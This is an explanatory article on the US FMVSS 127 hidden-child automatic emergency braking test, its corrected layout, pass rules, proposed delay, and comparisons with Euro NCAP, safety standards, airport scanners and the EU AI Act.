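Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets requirements for automatic emergency braking in new US cars and light trucks. Most of its pedestrian tests leave the dummy in full view, but one hides a child behind parked cars. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out the procedure:

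1. On a dry track in daylight, testers park two dummy cars to the right of the test car's path, one behind the other and facing the same way as the test car.
2. They put a child dummy just beyond the farther dummy car and 4 metres to the right of the path, where the parked cars hide it.
3. The test car approaches at a steady speed, which the testers may set anywhere from 10 to 50 km/h. The measured approach starts four seconds before the expected collision, or about 56 metres away at 50 km/h.
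4. The dummy walks into the road at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car didn't brake.
5. Once the car gives a warning or starts braking, the testers release the accelerator but leave the brake pedal alone.

The car passes if it warns the driver and brakes without touching the dummy. The test evaluates the whole system rather than the detector alone, since strong brakes can make up for a late detection.

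### The error in the first version

The first version of the rule, from May 2024, placed the parked cars about 1 metre from the side of the test car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, pointed out that this left narrow cars very little time to recognise the child and begin braking. In its example, a car 1.57 metres wide had about 0.35 seconds (Federal Register, 2024).

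A simple calculation shows where that figure comes from. Assume that the car can see the child as soon as the child passes the line of the parked cars' sides. The time left for recognition is then

$$t=\frac{w/2+g}{u}-t_b$$

where *w* is the car's width, *g* is the gap between its side and the parked cars, and *u* is the child's speed, 1.39 metres per second. The first term is the time the child needs to reach the middle of the car's front. The second, *t<sub>b</sub>*, is the stopping distance divided by the car's initial speed. With the Alliance's assumptions about braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 13 metres to stop, so *t<sub>b</sub>* is 0.93 seconds. The child needs (0.785 + 1) / 1.39 = 1.28 seconds, which leaves 0.35.

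The rule also allowed the test car to be 0.15 metres off its path and the parked cars to be 0.1 metres off their positions. If both deviations were at their limits and narrowed the gap, it shrank from 1 metre to 0.75. The formula then gives 0.17 seconds, close to the Alliance's figure of 0.15. At ten frames a second, that is one or two frames. A car 2 metres wide would have had 0.33 seconds under the same conditions, because the child has further to walk before reaching the middle of a wide car. The test was therefore unintentionally hardest for the narrowest cars.

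The agency checked the calculation, agreed and changed the layout in November 2024. The parked cars must now stand at least 2.2 metres from the path of the test car's centre and at least 1.15 metres from its side. By the same formula, the narrow car has 0.65 seconds if it keeps to its path and 0.54 seconds if it drifts 0.15 metres towards the parked cars. The Alliance had also asked for a lower maximum speed, but the agency kept it at 50 km/h.

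The Alliance had in effect run a small worst-case search on the test itself by combining the worst value of each tolerance with an unusually narrow car. Each tolerance looked harmless alone, and the problem appeared only in this combination.

### One contact is a failure

Carmakers also asked the agency to let a car pass if it avoided contact in most runs, for example five out of seven. The agency refused, so a single contact in a valid run counts as a failure, and the rule sets no limit on the number of runs.

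A car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 85% of the time, but would get through all seven runs without contact only 21% of the time.

The agency mainly argued that its older braking standard allows several attempts because a human driver presses the pedal and may need practice to get the best from the brakes. In FMVSS 127 tests, either a robot presses the pedal or nobody does. This answers the argument from precedent well, but sensors and software still cause variation, which Fremont and colleagues saw even in repeated runs of the same scenario. The agency expects cars designed to meet the standard to vary less because their makers will build in a margin. That is plausible, but no such fleet exists yet to confirm it. The Alliance noted that in the agency's own pedestrian tests, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 16 km/h, the lowest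 speed tested.

The strict rule makes more sense for a test of rare failures. If a car only had to pass most of the time, it could meet the requirement despite the occasional misses that an occlusion test is supposed to reveal.

### The deadline, the proposal and the lawsuit

The automatic emergency braking rule currently applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension has not been adopted. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment, and the 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts a final rule.

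NHTSA justifies the delay with early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Neither problem applies directly to the hidden-child test, which takes place in daylight at up to 50 km/h. But the agency is also asking for data on whether the rule is practicable and how often cars would brake unnecessarily, so the rule's requirements, as well as its date, could eventually change. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes safety campaigners who call the delay unnecessary. They find it hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

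The Alliance is also challenging the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed its petition in January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and the court put the case on hold that February at the government's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now fitted automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary agreement. The delay until 2031 therefore postpones the obligation to pass these particular tests, including the one with the hidden child, rather than the introduction of automatic braking.

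### Euro NCAP's version

Euro NCAP is Europe's voluntary safety rating, so a poor result costs a carmaker points but doesn't keep the car off the market. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) calls the 2026 changes to the rating its biggest overhaul in more than a decade. The hidden-child test in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) also uses two parked vehicles and a child moving at 5 km/h, but covers more conditions:

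| | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | Any from 10 to 50 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10 |
| Light | Day | Day and night |
| Where the car would hit the child | Middle of the front | Three points across the front |
| Parked vehicles | Two identical dummy cars | A smaller vehicle nearest the child's path, with a larger one behind it |
| Result | Pass or fail | Score based on impact speed |
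| Repeats after a failure | None | Two more runs, both of which must succeed |

The protocol combines six speeds, three impact points and two light conditions into 36 grid cells. It divides these into a standard range, which counts more, and an extended range. In a standard cell, a car earns the full score if it avoids the child and part of the score if it only slows down. In a 60 km/h test, hitting the child at up to 10 km/h still earns three-quarters of the score, and anything above 30 km/h earns nothing. The hidden-child test accounts for 2.5 of the 20 points available for pedestrians and cyclists.

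A graded score gives manufacturers a reason to improve cars that can't yet avoid every collision, and a lower impact speed can reduce a real child's injuries. But the score depends on both how early the car detects the dummy and how well it brakes, so it provides little information about why a car hit the dummy.

The manufacturer predicts the result for each of the 36 combinations, or cells, and Euro NCAP checks only a random sample in test drives, normally three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, for day and night separately. The draw excludes cells for which the manufacturer already predicts the worst result. Random checks discourage false predictions but can miss a single bad cell. If a standard range had 12 cells and the manufacturer had overstated the result for one, three random picks would include it only a quarter of the time.

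The protocol also includes "robustness layers", which change the standard scenario to make it less predictable. In some, the laboratory varies the child dummy's movement, for example by having it walk 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower than usual. In the earlier version of the test, the dummy always walked at 5 km/h.

Another layer changes the occluders. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists three variations for the hidden child:

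- The child starts a quarter closer to the point of impact.
- The child walks out between the two parked vehicles instead of in front of both.
- The two parked vehicles swap places, so that the larger one is nearer the child.

For these variations, the car only has to avoid the worst result. They come closer to a placement search than anything in FMVSS 127, but there are only three and manufacturers know them in advance. The manufacturer normally supports its claim for this layer with data from real driving, and the laboratory runs a physical test only if Euro NCAP requests one.

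### Fixed tests and searches

A fixed test is useful because two laboratories can run it on two cars and compare the results. Under US law, a safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. A rule that required a car to pass "a thorough search" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, because a manufacturer couldn't know in advance how thorough the search would be, and a car that passed a search of 1,000 simulations might fail one of 10,000.

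Manufacturers can design for a fixed test because they know the shape of the dummy, the direction it comes from and where the parked cars will stand. A detector trained on many images of this scene may do well in the test and still miss a child who steps out from behind a hedge. Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with a patch at one location, and it failed in much the same way when the patch moved.

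The US agency lets testers drive the car at any speed, in any direction and on any surface before the measured approach begins. According to the Federal Register, this is meant to stop manufacturers from designing a system that senses when a test is about to start. Testing at a range of speeds also helps, because a car tuned to brake well at exactly 40 km/h could still fail at 43 km/h.

Because the rule requires the car to pass at "any" speed from 10 to 50 km/h, a failure at one speed is enough to break the requirement, and a tester is free to look for that speed. FMVSS 127 is therefore already a worst-case requirement, with speed as the main variable. A future version could extend the same wording to the parked cars by allowing any position within stated limits that leaves the test car a minimum time to respond. The limits would be objective even if each tester chose different positions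 within them. The 2024 error shows that the drafters would first have to check that a car could physically pass at every corner of the permitted range.

A search can test layouts that nobody planned, but its results depend heavily on who runs it and how. Borg and colleagues found that failures may not carry over from one simulator to another, and an unsuccessful search may mean only that the tester chose a poor method. These problems are serious for a legal verdict but much less so for a manufacturer looking for faults, who can check each one afterwards.

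Worst-case search and fixed tests work best in sequence. A manufacturer or an independent laboratory searches in simulation, repeats the worst cases on a track, and passes those that reliably cause failures to whoever maintains the fixed test. These cases would fit well in Euro NCAP's list of variations. Drawing the test layout at random from a long list would also make it harder to design a system for any single layout.

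### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The industry's safety standards concern how a manufacturer argues that a system is safe enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a camera that works properly but can't recognise a half-hidden child. In the standard, such a weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it, such as a van parked in a particular place, are a triggering condition.

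It sorts driving scenarios by two questions, whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The system handles them | The developer must reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Harmless, but nobody has checked | The developer must look for them |

A worst-case search can find scenarios in the bottom right cell. Each discovery moves a scenario up to the "known" row, and the developer can then retrain the detector, change another part of the system or restrict where it operates. If that works, the scenario moves left.

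The number of unknown hazardous scenarios is much harder to establish. Finding 50 failures shows that there were at least 50 such scenarios, but not how many remain or how often drivers meet them. Falsification, one of the three purposes of simulation testing, adds to the known hazardous scenarios, but an argument about the remaining risk needs an estimate of the failure rate. A safety argument that lists only discovered and repaired failures therefore omits the remaining unknown hazards, which ISO 21448 also covers.

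ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for components that use machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive the component's requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data match those requirements, test the trained model, and keep monitoring it in use. They then combine the results in an assurance argument, a structured case for why the evidence supports the safety claim.

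To support such an argument, a requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to state, for example, the lowest visible fraction and the distance at which the detector must still work, and the longest acceptable gap in detection. A requirement to "detect pedestrians reliably" would be too vague for anyone to decide whether a failure found by a search breaks it. Both documents leave these values to the developer, who has to justify them. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standards while setting a visible-fraction limit that makes its detector look good. Outsiders can rarely check this, because manufacturers seldom publish complete safety cases.

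### What one failure would do to the SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a rare example of a pedestrian braking system whose code and full safety case are public. Researchers in Sweden built it as a demonstration. A YOLOv5 model trained on simulated images detects pedestrians, and a second network checks whether each image resembles the training data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that links each claim about a machine-learning component to its requirements, data, training and test results.

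Suppose a search finds that SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian in eight consecutive frames when a parked van hides them from the waist down. The first step is to check this scene against SMIRK's stated operating limits, which cover a straight rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and no objects except at most one pedestrian. The van is outside these limits, so the failure doesn't refute the existing safety claim.

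If someone drives past a parked van anyway, SMIRK's second network might flag the image as unfamiliar. But that network is designed to prevent unnecessary braking, so it would then reject the detection. This protects the car behind, but the pedestrian still depends on the driver. The safety case and the instructions to the driver would both need to state this clearly.

To include parked vehicles, the developers would have to change much more. One existing requirement limits the miss rate to 7% for pedestrians within 50 metres. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set were less than 65% visible, the detector could miss all of them and still meet the requirement. The developers would therefore need a separate requirement for occluded pedestrians, such as a maximum gap in detection for every allowed placement that leaves at least half the body visible. The discovered failure would violate that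 requirement.

They would then add occluded pedestrians to the training data, retrain the detector and run a new search on scenes reserved for it. They would use random placements to estimate how often the detector fails, and the failure rate claimed in the safety case should be no lower than the rule of three allows.

Lowering the system's speed limit might be cheaper than changing the detector. In the corrected FMVSS layout, a car at 50 km/h has 0.65 seconds to recognise the child, while the same formula gives 0.97 seconds at 30 km/h. A detector that needed 0.9 seconds to find a partly hidden child would fail at 50 km/h but pass at 30 km/h. The developers could keep that detector and restrict the system to 30 km/h beside parked cars, as long as they could show that the car reliably recognises when it is beside them.

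### Baggage detectors and restricted standards

Much less of this is public for baggage scanners. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) approves airport screening equipment, and the government's Transportation Security Laboratory tests whether it detects what it should. In Europe, laboratories test equipment under the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference, and the results support approval under EU law.

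Both systems keep their detailed detection requirements secret, because a list of what a scanner must find also shows what it may miss. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approval tests include heavily overlapped items, how the laboratories choose the arrangements, or what share of items a detector may miss. Neither authority has published an occlusion criterion comparable to the hidden-child test in FMVSS 127. The approval tests may well contain one, but a published experiment such as X-Adv can't show whether an approved detector would meet it.

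When the software marks a suspicious area, an officer usually examines the image and may open the bag. This catches many false alarms but is a weaker safeguard against misses, because officers have less reason to look closely at an unmarked bag. Where an authority allows software to clear bags without anyone viewing the image, that safeguard is gone, and the detector's worst-case performance matters much more.

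EU rules also provide for threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of prohibited items into images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. The inserted items appear among many kinds of clutter, much as they would if a detector test placed them at random. The purpose is to measure and train screeners, but an authority could also record how the automatic detector responds to the same images. This would give the authority a large random sample from real luggage, which research datasets lack, provided the software combines the two images according to the physics of X-rays.

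### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, to cope with errors in their surroundings, and to resist inputs designed to fool them. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most of the detectors discussed here. The Act treats road vehicles and civil aviation security as areas with their own approval systems. It amends the EU laws for those areas so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new technical rules. Carmakers and scanner manufacturers will be affected only once the Commission has done so, and the two starting dates don't determine when that will be.

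Aviation law doesn't cover scanners at a courthouse or concert hall, and the Act doesn't list screening bags for weapons as a high-risk use. Article 15 therefore probably doesn't apply to the detectors in these scanners, unless another product law makes it apply.

Even where Article 15 applies, it does not specify a visible fraction, search budget or acceptable miss rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply these. An occlusion search could be good evidence of robustness under the Act, but a manufacturer might also try to satisfy the Act with average scores on a slightly noisier test set.
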